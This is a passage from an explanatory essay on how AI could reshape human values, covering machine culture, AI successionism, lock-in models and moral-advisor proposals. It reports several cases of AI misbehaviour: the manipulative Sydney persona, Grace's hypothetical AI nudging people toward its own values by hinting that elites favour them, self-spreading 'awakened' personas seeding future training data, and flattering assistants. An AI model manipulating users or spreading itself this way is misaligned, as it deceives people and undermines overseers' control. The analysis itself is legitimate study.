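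One of Sahoo's examples is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in early 2023. Accounts of Sydney spread online and became training data for later models, and researchers found they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave like it. Users drew the persona out and journalists publicised it, so people did much of the spreading, as they did with the glue recipe, although Sahoo attributes the spread to AI training and not to people.

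Sahoo also contrasts AI with the printing press, which shaped human participation in culture but could not replace it. Guilbeault and colleagues report the opposite view, that AI models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press because they summarise and reorganise what people have made.

Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to review new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them, because people may not object once their preferences have changed. Regulators would also track an index of human influence, which would combine the human share of cultural production, curation and social interaction with the diversity of AI output. The index could fall while people's lives improved, because it measures who makes culture and how varied it is. Sahoo accepts that a community might legitimately choose more AI involvement even as its index fell, and sees no clean solution. The definition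 of memetic capture has a related weakness, since people who were content with their culture could be either captured or well served.

### Changing values without taking over

In Kulveit's and Sahoo's accounts, nobody has to intend the change. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has suggested that an AI system with unusual values might promote them openly instead of waiting for a chance to take over the world. Her example is an AI that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a popular logo, invent a slang word, or imply to the billions of people it talks to that the elite already like such things.

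Grace argues that this could be a better bet for the AI than a small chance of total control, since 1 per cent of the world might be worth about 1 per cent of the future. Attempts to change human values might therefore come well before AI could take over, although they would be easier to spot than hidden plans. She doesn't assume the result would be bad, since people might lose little if their symbols happened to please an AI. But small influences can add up. In the worked example of people and AI copying each other, even a slight push towards a fixed value eventually brought everyone to it, because nothing pulled them back.

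### Indifference or hostility

Several readers who replied to *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* asked why a culture that no longer depended on people would harm them. Removing human harm from the formula above takes away a disadvantage of harmful beliefs but gives them no advantage. One reader noted that most of the world's ideas don't depend on the Xhosa either, yet world culture has not turned against the Xhosa. Another suggested that the ideas AI systems copy most readily might be strange without favouring AI.

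A culture indifferent to human interests could still be dangerous, because it might accidentally destroy the conditions people need to live well. But human values change only if people adopt new ones, and people then become hosts of the culture again. The new values would have to be simple enough to remember and attractive enough to accept, and people could notice if those values did harm.

The danger therefore depends on how easily ideas pass from AI systems to people, and also on communication among AI systems. A harmful idea from an isolated chatbot may reach only one user, whereas a group of AI systems could refine it over many rounds. Kulveit doesn't think AI systems would need superhuman powers of persuasion. He says the philosopher William MacAskill is not exceptionally persuasive, yet helped create a movement that led many people to give away money and change careers.

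The analogy with biology supports indifference to human interests more than hostility. In *The Causes and Consequences of Changes in Virulence following Pathogen Host Shifts*, experiments with flies showed that a virus can become much more or much less harmful in a new host. According to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, viruses that have recently jumped to humans tend to spread less well if they are extremely deadly, while mild ones may escape notice. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests in *Persona Parasitology* that ideas from AI might be harmful because many of the worst human pandemics came from animals, but also calls the outcome "pretty unclear". These pandemics are weak evidence, because people notice pandemics far more than harmless infections.

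Social media platforms already spread posts whether or not the people who believe them are sane or powerful, and the results have not been catastrophic. The reader who made this comparison put the chance of a catastrophic version with AI at about 10 per cent, assuming that people had advanced AI advisers that did what their users intended.

### How it might happen

Another reader complained that discussions of gradual disempowerment rarely give concrete mechanisms. Kulveit answered with a list:

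- People come to see AI systems as humanity's rightful successors and give them resources.
- People upload their minds to computers, with unclear results.
- People "merge" with AI in ways that leave them as its puppets.
- People plug themselves into machines that give them constant pleasure, and stop caring about the real world.
- AI-shaped culture gradually restricts people's freedom in the name of preventing harm.
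- Ideologies that claim to have solved morality persuade people to spend resources on arbitrary things.

The reader found the list useful but doubted that it described a special crisis, because people already use resources badly by their own standards. The gap between adequate and excellent use might matter more than the losses Kulveit fears.

Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives the most detailed account of the first mechanism. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but also want to see themselves as good. Successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity, resolves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes. It can draw on familiar ideas, such as that humans are cruel, AI systems are our children, or progress is inevitable. The account is plausible, but it also explains more common beliefs, such as that the risk is low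 or that responsible people should build AI first, so it doesn't show that successionism will prevail. AI companies also have reasons to train their systems against successionism, since they want products that seem harmless.

The closest thing to an observed case is a set of AI personas that Adele Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). From about April 2025, some users, mostly of ChatGPT 4o, reported that they had "awakened" a persona preoccupied with spirals and consciousness. Many then posted the persona's manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and shared prompts that could produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some manifestos were meant to influence the training of future models. Lopez judged most cases harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but she found that some were benign and that psychosis was rare. She found the cases by searching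 at least hundreds of online accounts, so her evidence cannot show how common they were.

Douglas uses theories of parasites to predict how harmful these personas will be. Those that depend on a long relationship with one user should become milder, since they need that user to keep coming back. Personas that get users to recruit others can be more harmful, and those that spread through training data can be more harmful still, because a user has to upload the text only once. Douglas wrote that it would count against the theory if the personas had not split into distinct types by late 2026.

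### Whether people have to admire AI

Many of these mechanisms would work even if nobody admired AI.

| How values might change | Would people have to admire AI? | What else would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms choose what people see | No | People keep relying on the algorithms |
| AI produces most stories, news and music | No | People absorb values from what they consume |
| AI companions and mentors replace human ones | Not necessarily; trust or affection might be enough | Users take the AI's views seriously |
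| Ideas that developed among AI systems reach people | No, but it would help | AI systems persuade people to adopt them |
| An AI promotes its own values | No, but it would help | The AI has such values and a large audience |
| People persuade one another that AI should replace humanity | No | The belief eases their discomfort about AI |

But producing most culture may bring less influence than it seems. One reader of Davidson's essay gave the example of Voltaire, whom French aristocrats read despite his hostility to them because few writers were as witty. If AI made witty writing plentiful, people could choose equally entertaining work that took their side. Groups that favoured human interests might then keep an audience while producing only 1 per cent of the content. Admiration would also matter more, because people might accept unwelcome views from an AI they admired even when they could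 easily find more agreeable ones elsewhere.

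## The view that AI will stop human values from changing

Other researchers worry about the opposite, that AI will stop human values from changing. AI systems learn from what people have already written and the preferences they have expressed. If people take some of their values from these systems, they may keep returning to what they used to think. The end point would be lock-in, a state in which a population's values or beliefs have stopped changing and are hard to change.

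Stable values can be good, since few people would mind if opposition to slavery never changed. But an AI trained on the writing of 1750 would have treated slavery as normal, and people who relied on that AI might have taken longer to oppose slavery.

### How old the values in AI are

The argument assumes that AI systems reflect the values of the past. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, using four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked the models how adults in 40 countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running poll on matters such as religion, authority and tolerance. When the question named a country but no year, the models' answers were closest to surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one, depending on the model. The models also understated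 change, typically reproducing between 45 and 68 per cent of the shift in ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction.

Part of the lag may come from the method. A model with random errors about a country could match an earlier survey but never a later one, because no later survey exists. Some errors also pointed forwards. Most of the countries had been moving towards "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation, and three of the four models placed countries further in that direction than the latest survey did.

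*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with surveys from 72 countries. When the questions named no year, the models' answers matched the newest survey best in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases. When asked about two different years, the models gave similar answers even where opinion had shifted a lot, as it did on abortion in Canada between 1999 and 2022. However, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found that models agreed most with the latest opinions. It suggests this is because the people who rate answers during training hold present-day views.

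A model's picture of a country is also separate from the values in its advice. It could describe Canada as it was ten years ago and still give advice that suits Canadians today. But when someone uses a model to represent public opinion, its picture of the public shapes its advice. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gives the example of courts, which often have to decide what a reasonable person would have done. A model trained before the #MeToo movement might give them the standards of a past majority.

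A lag of a few years would not stop values from changing if companies kept retraining their models on new opinions, but it might if those opinions came from people who had copied the old models.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback loop will lead populations to settle on false beliefs. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI system and a group of people try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines it with the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate draws on the people's estimates, and people never talk to one another directly.

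The trouble is double counting. Suppose Ana's measurements suggest the number is 12. The AI learns from her and moves its own estimate towards 12. Ana sees this, takes it as independent support and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her greater confidence.

Whether the loop gets out of hand depends on trust. A trust of 1 means treating another's judgement as being as reliable as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as reliable as it claims to be. The loop amplifies itself if

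(number of people) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1

When trust between people and the AI is high enough, evidence that passes from one person to the AI and back to everybody ends up with more total weight than it started with. With 100 people, this happens when trust in each direction is above 0.1. Old evidence then gains weight exponentially, while new measurements add to it only steadily, so the group becomes certain of a number that depends mostly on its early errors. At or below this threshold, everyone eventually finds the right answer.

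In this model, lock-in therefore comes from both the feedback loop and too much trust. Admiration for AI could contribute by raising people's trust.

Although the group is sure to be wrong under this result, its error may be small because the early errors of many people partly cancel out. Having many users also doesn't guarantee lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI simply averaged the views of 100 people, giving each a weight of 0.01, the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

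The model is also about a question with a right answer. Many questions of value may not have one, but people could still mistake their own opinions for independent support when an AI repeats them.

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation with opinions in place of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with views taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, on topics such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. The same model also played an authority that read all the views and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views.

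On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple averaging would have kept it near the middle, so the way the language model summarised or revised opinions probably pushed it to one side. The simulated people also had no new experiences between rounds, and new experiences are one thing that could break such a loop in real life.

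### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They removed conversations that looked automated. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, and software arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with narrow concepts at the tips and broad ones near the root. Diversity is low if two concepts picked at random from users' messages usually sit on the same small branch. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

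Qiu and colleagues predicted that diversity would fall over time, and that it would fall faster once the website switched to a newer version of a model, because the newer version had learned from more recent human data.

The first prediction had mixed results. On the main measure, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second had more support. The trend in diversity bent downwards at all three version switches they could study, but for one of them the result depended on which measure of diversity they used. They also followed the 1 per cent of users who used the site most, adjusting for language, date and other differences. All six measures of diversity were lower after more version switches, but only two of these effects were statistically significant.

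Qiu and colleagues therefore describe their evidence as "partially supporting" the hypothesis. They don't know why diversity fell after the switches and could not rule out every other cause. Also, a fall in diversity is only a possible early sign of lock-in.

A more basic problem is that the test recorded which subjects people raised, not what they thought about them. A hundred users who all asked about abortion would look uniform even if they disagreed about it. Someone could also raise new subjects every month without changing their opinions.

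*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a large field study of finished work, similarly found that shared AI tools made people's solutions more alike in expression and structure, without necessarily narrowing the strategies behind them. Competition may have helped keep those strategies varied, because leaderboards reward people for trying something different.

### Assistants that remember their users' old values

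The lock-in hypothesis concerns one AI that learns from everybody. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind instead consider a case where each person has an assistant that learns only from that person.

For example, a 25-year-old might tell an AI assistant that their career comes first. At 35, they have a child and are starting to want more time at home, but the assistant still plans their week around getting promoted. Its suggestions are consistent with all the information it has about them, and make it a little harder for them to change their priorities.

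In the mathematical model, a set of values is a point in space, and three points matter for each person. V is what the person values now. M is the assistant's record of what the person has valued. E is the set of values that would serve the person best in the current environment. In each step,

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(N − V) + small random changes

change in M = λ(V − M)

N is the average of the neighbours' values, and s is the strength of their influence. The learning weight w is how strongly experience moves people towards E. The assistant's learning rate λ is how quickly its record catches up with the person. At λ = 0.05, the record closes a twentieth of the gap in each step.

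Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that their use of the term may not be standard. α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record, and is unrelated to the α in Egozi and Ram's model of popularity. The name is confusing because an assistant with a high α is influential but not necessarily well aligned in the usual sense.

### How far people fall behind

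If the environment moves at a steady speed v, we can find the long-run lag by considering one person and leaving out random changes. We can also leave out neighbours, because in a shared environment they are on average just as far behind, so copying them does not help the population catch up.

Once the system has settled, V, M and E all move at speed v. For M to do so,

λ(V − M) = v

so the assistant's record trails the person by v/λ. For V to do so,

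w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v

Replacing V − M with v/λ and solving for E − V gives the person's lag behind the environment:

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

This agrees with the formula for the lag that Tomašev and colleagues derive, (α + λ)v/(λw). Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. An assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ, so a persuasive assistant adds little lag if it learns quickly and a lot if it learns slowly.

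The table uses v = 0.01 and w = 0.1. In the model, the chance that someone uses the assistant is exp(−γ(V − M)²), where γ measures how much a poor match puts people off. The last column uses the paper's default value of γ = 5.

| Assistant | Lag behind the environment | Lag in steps | Gap between person and assistant | Chance of using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 | – | – |
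| α = 0.5, λ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.02 | Over 99% |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.05 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.2 | 82% |
| α = 0.5, λ = 0.05 | 1.1 | 110 | 0.2 | 82% |

With a slow assistant (λ = 0.05), raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 more than triples the lag. The gap between the person and the assistant stays the same, so the person has no reason to trust the assistant less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". People judge the assistant by how well it matches them, and it matches them well because both are out of date. An assistant that flattered its user would make the trap harder to notice.

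The equations model only part of this trap. In the basic version, α does not depend on how often people use the assistant, so the assistant would pull just as strongly on someone who had almost stopped using it. How often people use it affects only how well they do on the tasks they hand over.

In the model, people's values also keep changing as fast as the environment does, but with a delay. The delay can be serious if a step is a year and trivial if it is a day, but the model does not specify how long a step is. Tomašev and colleagues also do not estimate α or w from data.

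### Sudden changes and slow institutions

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with assistants. Stronger alignment left people further from the values that suited their environment. It also slowed their recovery when the environment changed suddenly, as it might after an ecological crisis or a technological breakthrough. Recovery took longest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

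After one extreme change, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with α = 0.5 was still far behind and still using its assistants heavily when the simulation ended about 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues describe this second population as trapped, but they also prove that the system always recovers eventually. With their default settings (λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves about every 89 steps at α = 0.5, compared with every 32 steps at α = 0.1.

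Values come closer to stopping when institutions respond to them. Laws, schools and workplaces are part of people's environment, and they change partly because people want them to. If people fall behind, institutions do too, which leaves people with less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If outside forces such as new technology would move the environment at speed v, and institutions adjust to people's values at rate κ, the actual speed is

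v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

When κ and w are both 0.1, society without assistants moves at half the speed of the outside forces. With assistants, it moves at a twelfth of their speed when α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05.

### The remedy and its difficulty

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence when a person's values are far from E and restores it once the person has caught up. The assistant should also learn faster while its influence is reduced. Otherwise its record will still reflect the person's old values and pull them back toward those values as its influence returns.

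To do this, the assistant would have to know how far the person's values are from E. The programmer sets E in a simulation, but in life nobody knows exactly which values would best suit a changing world. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real assistant would have to rely on indirect signals. An assistant that acted on its own guess about E would be judging which changes in its user were improvements, and might resist the others.

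Faster learning alone avoids this problem, because the assistant only has to track its user's current values. In the example above, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 1.1 to 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth. The system might also treat a passing mood as a change of values.

### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the assistant has no values of its own. M only follows V, so if the environment doesn't change, everybody ends up at E whatever α is. The model therefore can't show people moving towards an AI's values, which happened in the earlier example of people copying an AI.

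An extension in the paper's appendix adds this possibility by letting the developer's values also pull on M. If the strength of this pull and the assistant's learning rate are both 0.05, α is 0.5 and w is 0.1, people settle 71 per cent of the way from E to the developer's values, even in an environment that never changes. Unlike the lag, this shift does not shrink when the environment changes more slowly.

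The model also assumes that each environment has a best set of values, and counts any distance from it as a loss. This builds in the conclusion that holding on to old values is harmful. If a country slid towards dictatorship, valuing obedience and silence might bring people the most success, and an assistant that kept reminding them of their former values could do some good. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and give the erosion of human rights protections as an example.

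The simulated population is fixed as well, so nobody is born or dies. Much value change happens because young people form different values from their parents. A child would have no old values for an assistant to preserve, so what the child learned from it would depend more on whoever set it up.

### Communities that want to stay as they are

Qiu's and Tomašev's teams treat lock-in as an accident, but some parents and communities might choose it. Families who want to pass on a strict faith already select their children's schools, books and friends. This takes a lot of work, and the approved books and films are often duller than the ones everyone else enjoys. Children also leave home and meet people who live differently.

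AI could remove many of these obstacles. It could write exciting novels that never question the family's beliefs, teach biology well while leaving out evolution, and check every message a child receives. If people no longer needed jobs, children would also lose less by never learning to get along in the wider society. Parents might feel a greater need to protect their children if AI filled the outside world with media designed to capture children's attention.

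Another extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues shows how much such a shield could matter. In it, a share φ of what people learn about the world comes through the assistant, which presents it in line with its record. At φ = 0.9, the lag of 1.1 in the earlier example grows to 12.8. At φ = 1, people learn nothing directly from the environment, and their values change only through random variation and the influence of neighbours. Parents who controlled both the assistant and the neighbours could nearly stop their children's values from changing.

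Companies might offer the same protection to adults. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a scenario in which AI agents lead people towards the truth in many areas, but some become very good at keeping their users committed to one worldview. These agents then compete for people who haven't yet chosen a side, because committed believers are much harder to convert.

This kind of lock-in would be hard to detect with the methods used on WildChat. Each community's values would stop changing, but the differences between communities would remain, so diversity across the whole population might not fall. A better test would be whether children still grew up to hold different values from their parents.

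The scenario is speculative, but some communities, such as the Amish and Hutterites, have stayed isolated for generations without AI. AI could also weaken isolation. A teenager might use another chatbot to get around the filters, and a community that relied on a commercial AI tutor would let in the values of the company that trained it. Governments can also limit isolation by requiring schools to teach certain subjects.

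## The views that AI adds little, or could improve human values

Some researchers doubt that AI would strongly influence what people value, because values already change without AI and people are hard to persuade. Others hope AI could help people acquire better values. By contrast, those who fear runaway machine culture and those who fear lock-in both expect AI's influence to be strong and mostly unwelcome.

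### Values that already drift

Robin Hanson thinks shared norms were drifting in harmful directions long before chatbots. One person can try a new way of running a shop, and others can copy it if it works, but nobody can try a new marriage norm alone, because it works only if the people around them share it. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson compares such norms to the features that all members of a species share. Those features improve mainly when some species die out and others survive, and he argues that shared norms likewise improve only when whole cultures compete.

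Selection between cultures can remove harmful norms only if there are many different cultures, those with harmful norms fail more often, and norms change slowly enough for these failures to remove the bad changes. Hanson claims that all three conditions have worsened. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite world culture. Health, wealth and peace now keep cultures alive whatever their norms. People also treat activists who campaign for new norms as heroes, so norms change quickly for reasons that have little to do with a culture's survival.

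Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop within about a century, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, repopulate the world. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts the diagnosis but doubts the forecast. Hanson's forecast relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson also think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size.

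Even if the forecast is wrong, Hanson's account affects how to judge AI's influence on values. Values would also change without AI, so AI is responsible only for the difference between what people come to value and what they would have valued anyway.

### Whether AI deserves special attention

Hanson has also argued that people who worry about value drift have no special reason to focus on AI. Humans can already hold a very wide range of values, and genetic engineering may widen it further. AI systems could in principle value anything, but at first they will take on social roles near humans or that humans used to fill, which may limit how strange their values become. Hanson accepts that AI may speed up change, but he thinks people should measure drift against the general pace of change, so a century's worth of drift would be no worse if it happened in a decade.

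That is hard to accept if people need a fixed amount of time to notice a mistake. Parents who adopt a new way of raising children don't see the results for about twenty years, however fast the economy grows.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, disagrees with Hanson's conclusion. He argues that human biology strongly favours certain values and that AI systems need not share this bias. This is a reason to worry about what AI systems will value, but people who learn from AI will still have human biology, which may limit how far their own values can move.

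Garfinkel also doubts that value drift has driven much long-run social change. When people took up farming, their societies became less equal and more accepting of slavery, but he thinks that technology and economics caused most of this and that values changed in response. Vegetarianism is a counterexample. It has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite the two regions' fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agrees that such differences matter and can last, but thinks technology has mattered more over very long periods. If he is right, AI might change values mainly by changing how people work and live, even if nobody copied AI.

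### How hard people are to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. He bases this on epistemic vigilance, the ability to judge how much to trust what others say. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) traces the idea to Dan Sperber and colleagues, who proposed in 2010 that humans evolved ways to check whether a source is reliable and whether a claim is plausible.

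In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier points out that about a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of the ancient physician Galen. This challenges the common explanation that Western doctors bled their patients for centuries because they deferred to Galen. Mercier thinks people find it intuitive that a sick body contains something bad that has to come out, and that physicians invented theories afterwards to justify bloodletting. Prestigious people may therefore get the credit for ideas that would have spread without them. Similarly, someone who seems to have picked up an opinion from a chatbot may have been about to adopt it anyway.

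Evidence from politics supports Mercier's view. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. In studies with more than 194,000 participants across 40 countries, people were good at telling true news from false, and they doubted true news more often than they believed false news.

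Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about language models making public debate worse, though he admitted he did not know much about them. He thinks people's attention is what limits persuasion, because the internet already holds far more articles than anyone could read. His earlier paper with Simon and Altay, *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), similarly argued that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI misinformation were overblown. Alberto Acerbi, who studies digital media and cultural evolution, still describes people as "generally wary learners" in *Digital media and cultural evolution* (2026). He also worked on *Machine culture*, which describes chatbots as cultural models, so he evidently thinks wary learners can still learn from machines.

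Most of this evidence concerns adverts and false news, which reach people who did not ask for them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to end a quarrel with their sister has chosen the source and is already paying attention. Mercier himself thinks conversation is more persuasive than mass media. He cites an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at home about trans rights for 20 minutes and changed their attitudes by a small but detectable amount. He also expects the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them.

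Mercier doubted that anyone could hold such conversations on a large scale, but chatbots now do. His remaining objection is that personalised arguments may not spread. Much persuasion happens when people pass on what convinced them, but if an argument appeals only to the person it was written for, that person cannot use it to convince friends.

### What repeated surveys show

Repeated surveys of the same people also suggest that adults seldom change their views permanently. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The same people answered each question three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

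People often gave different answers from one survey to the next, and Kiley and Vaisey wanted to know whether they had really changed their minds. If they had, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people were wavering around a settled view, the first two answers should be equally useful. The test estimates the third answer as

α + β[φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)]

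where α and β adjust for the average and for how consistently people answer. A φ of 1 indicates lasting change, and a φ of 0.5 indicates a settled view. For example, suppose that someone answers 1 and then 3 on a four-point scale. Setting α to 0 and β to 1, the formula predicts a third answer of 3 if the change lasts and 2 if the view is settled.

About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then applied a different statistical method to the same questions, analysing each group of respondents separately. Of the 536 resulting datasets, 71 per cent fitted settled views better, 16 per cent fitted lasting change better, and the rest were inconclusive. Views on gender, civil liberties and trust in other people were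 especially settled. Only three questions, about reading newspapers, owning a gun and going to bars, showed lasting change in every group.

Vaisey and Kiley conclude that, on most issues, changes in people's social circles permanently alter their attitudes too rarely to detect, if they do so at all. This is good evidence for the view that AI adds little, since a new circle of friends seems at least as strong an influence as a chatbot.

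But each group took part for only about four years, and all finished before people had chatbots. Vaisey and Kiley accept that settled attitudes could still change in new circumstances. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites longer-running surveys that found changes after major life events, and proposes a model in which early experience matters but people can still change later. In the German surveys described earlier, values also kept changing up to age 40.

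A population's values can also change while most adults keep theirs. In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change among the young, and attribute most cultural change to new generations replacing older ones. AI might therefore have its largest effect on people who grow up with it.

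If adult life lasts 60 years, about a third of adults are replaced in 20 years. If support for some value is 15 percentage points higher among the new adults than among those they replace, overall support rises by about 5 points without anyone changing their mind. A survey that followed only existing adults would miss this rise.

### Why past change may be a poor guide

The fact that values changed before AI does not tell us how much they will change with it. Guilbeault and colleagues expect AI to introduce new evolutionary dynamics into culture as well as speed up existing ones. Hanson's account of cultural drift raises another concern. If the world already has too few distinct cultures, a handful of AI systems teaching people everywhere could make the problem worse.

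Vigilance may also work less well on machines. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* suggests that AI text may not trigger the checks people evolved for human sources, and that its scientific style may help it pass checks on content. Maynard (2026) proposes in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that the features chatbots acquire when companies make them more useful may let them bypass vigilance, even when they are accurate and nobody intends to deceive. Magnus (2025) similarly argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new challenge to the strategies people use for judging familiar sources.

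Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, gives the clearest account of how AI could mislead people. People tend to trust fluent, confident prose, and chatbots write that way whether or not they are right. But readers also automatically compare each claim with what they already know, and they read more slowly when a sentence contradicts it, even if the task requires them to ignore the contradiction. The danger is that they notice the contradiction but trust the confident tone anyway. Kubsch notes that researchers have not yet measured how well people resist this when an AI is confidently wrong.

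If the same check applies to values, it should protect adults more than children. An adult who cares about honesty will probably notice when a chatbot recommends a lie. A seven-year-old has fewer firm views to compare the advice with, and so does anyone facing a new question, such as whether a married person may have an AI companion.

Vigilant people also accept trustworthy sources. Simon and Altay say people believe scientists and journalists largely because these sources have proved competent and reliable. An AI that was usually right could earn trust in the same way. It would be reasonable to trust that AI on matters of fact, but its record on facts would be weak evidence that its values were good.

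### Competition among AI cultures

Value drift can also be an improvement. Few people today regret that support for laws against interracial marriage disappeared, and AI might help bring about similar changes.

Hanson argues in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* that capitalist competition could drive cultural evolution among AI systems strongly enough to end cultural drift. Companies could make digital workers faster than the economy grows, so wages would fall to what it costs to keep a worker running. Groups of AI systems with wasteful norms would then fail, as poor human societies did in the past. Hanson thinks people would allow this because they object less to markets running the lives of AI systems than to markets running their own.

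Hanson sees two ways people might prevent it. They might love AI systems too much and give them rights that protect them from the market, or fear them too much and force them to follow human culture, in which case the AI systems would share its drift. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work.

One reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become better adapted, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Norms that make AI systems profitable do not necessarily improve people's lives. Kulveit fears a similar process. Hanson's hope makes most sense to someone who sees digital minds as humanity's descendants and mainly wants civilisation to continue. His hope gives little reason to expect human values to improve, since norms that suited workers who could be copied at will might suit people badly.

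### Artificial moral advisors

Other proposals aim to improve people's values directly. An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that gives people moral advice meant to improve their beliefs, judgement or behaviour. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) describes several versions. Savulescu and Maslen proposed an advisor that steps in to reduce its user's biases, and Giubilini and Savulescu have also supported the idea. Lara and Deckers preferred one that discusses moral questions with its user in the style of Socrates. Dietrich went furthest and suggested that machines could take over moral decisions completely.

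Suppose a manager is choosing between two job candidates. The first kind of advisor might point out that she tends to favour graduates of her own university. A Socratic advisor might ask whether she would still prefer the same candidate if the two had swapped universities, and the last kind would make the choice for her.

Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* sets out the case for following AI's moral advice before arguing against it. People often care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones, and they neglect future generations. An AI could weigh everyone's interests consistently and would not get tired or upset. If it reliably made better moral decisions than people, ignoring it could look negligent.

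### The case against moral deference

Many philosophers think that people should not simply take moral beliefs from someone else, however reliable that person is. When a physicist says there are more than four phases of matter, we can reasonably believe it without checking. But Landes and colleagues note that it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so.

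Philosophers give different explanations for why moral deference seems odd. Alison Hills and Robert Howell argue that it limits a person's moral growth. Fileva objects that people who defer contribute less to their moral community, and Crisp regards deference as a failure of virtue.

Hills's concern is partly about understanding. Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse to report a colleague's mistake, and he does. A month later, another colleague makes a similar mistake, but this time nobody could have been hurt. If the nurse understood that the first report mattered because it protected patients, he can work out whether the same reason applies now. Otherwise, he has to ask again.

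Cosmos Institute makes a related argument from Adam Smith, who thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. People get better at this through practice, which they miss when they ask a chatbot for the answer. For example, a small child might ask why he can't take a friend's toy when the friend has two. Parent and child both learn from the parent's attempt to explain fairness, even if an AI might explain it better.

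Deference to AI also makes moral progress easier to reverse. A person who opposes cruelty to animals only because of an AI's answers may stop opposing it when a new version gives different ones. If millions of people relied on the same system, they could all adopt a better value and lose it within a few years, and few could tell which change was the mistake.

These arguments don't show that deference is always wrong. If someone is about to do serious harm, the potential victim has good reason to want that person to follow sound advice, whether or not they understand it. Children also take many of their values on trust and come to understand them later, so deference may do little damage if people grow out of it.

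### Advice that works through reasons

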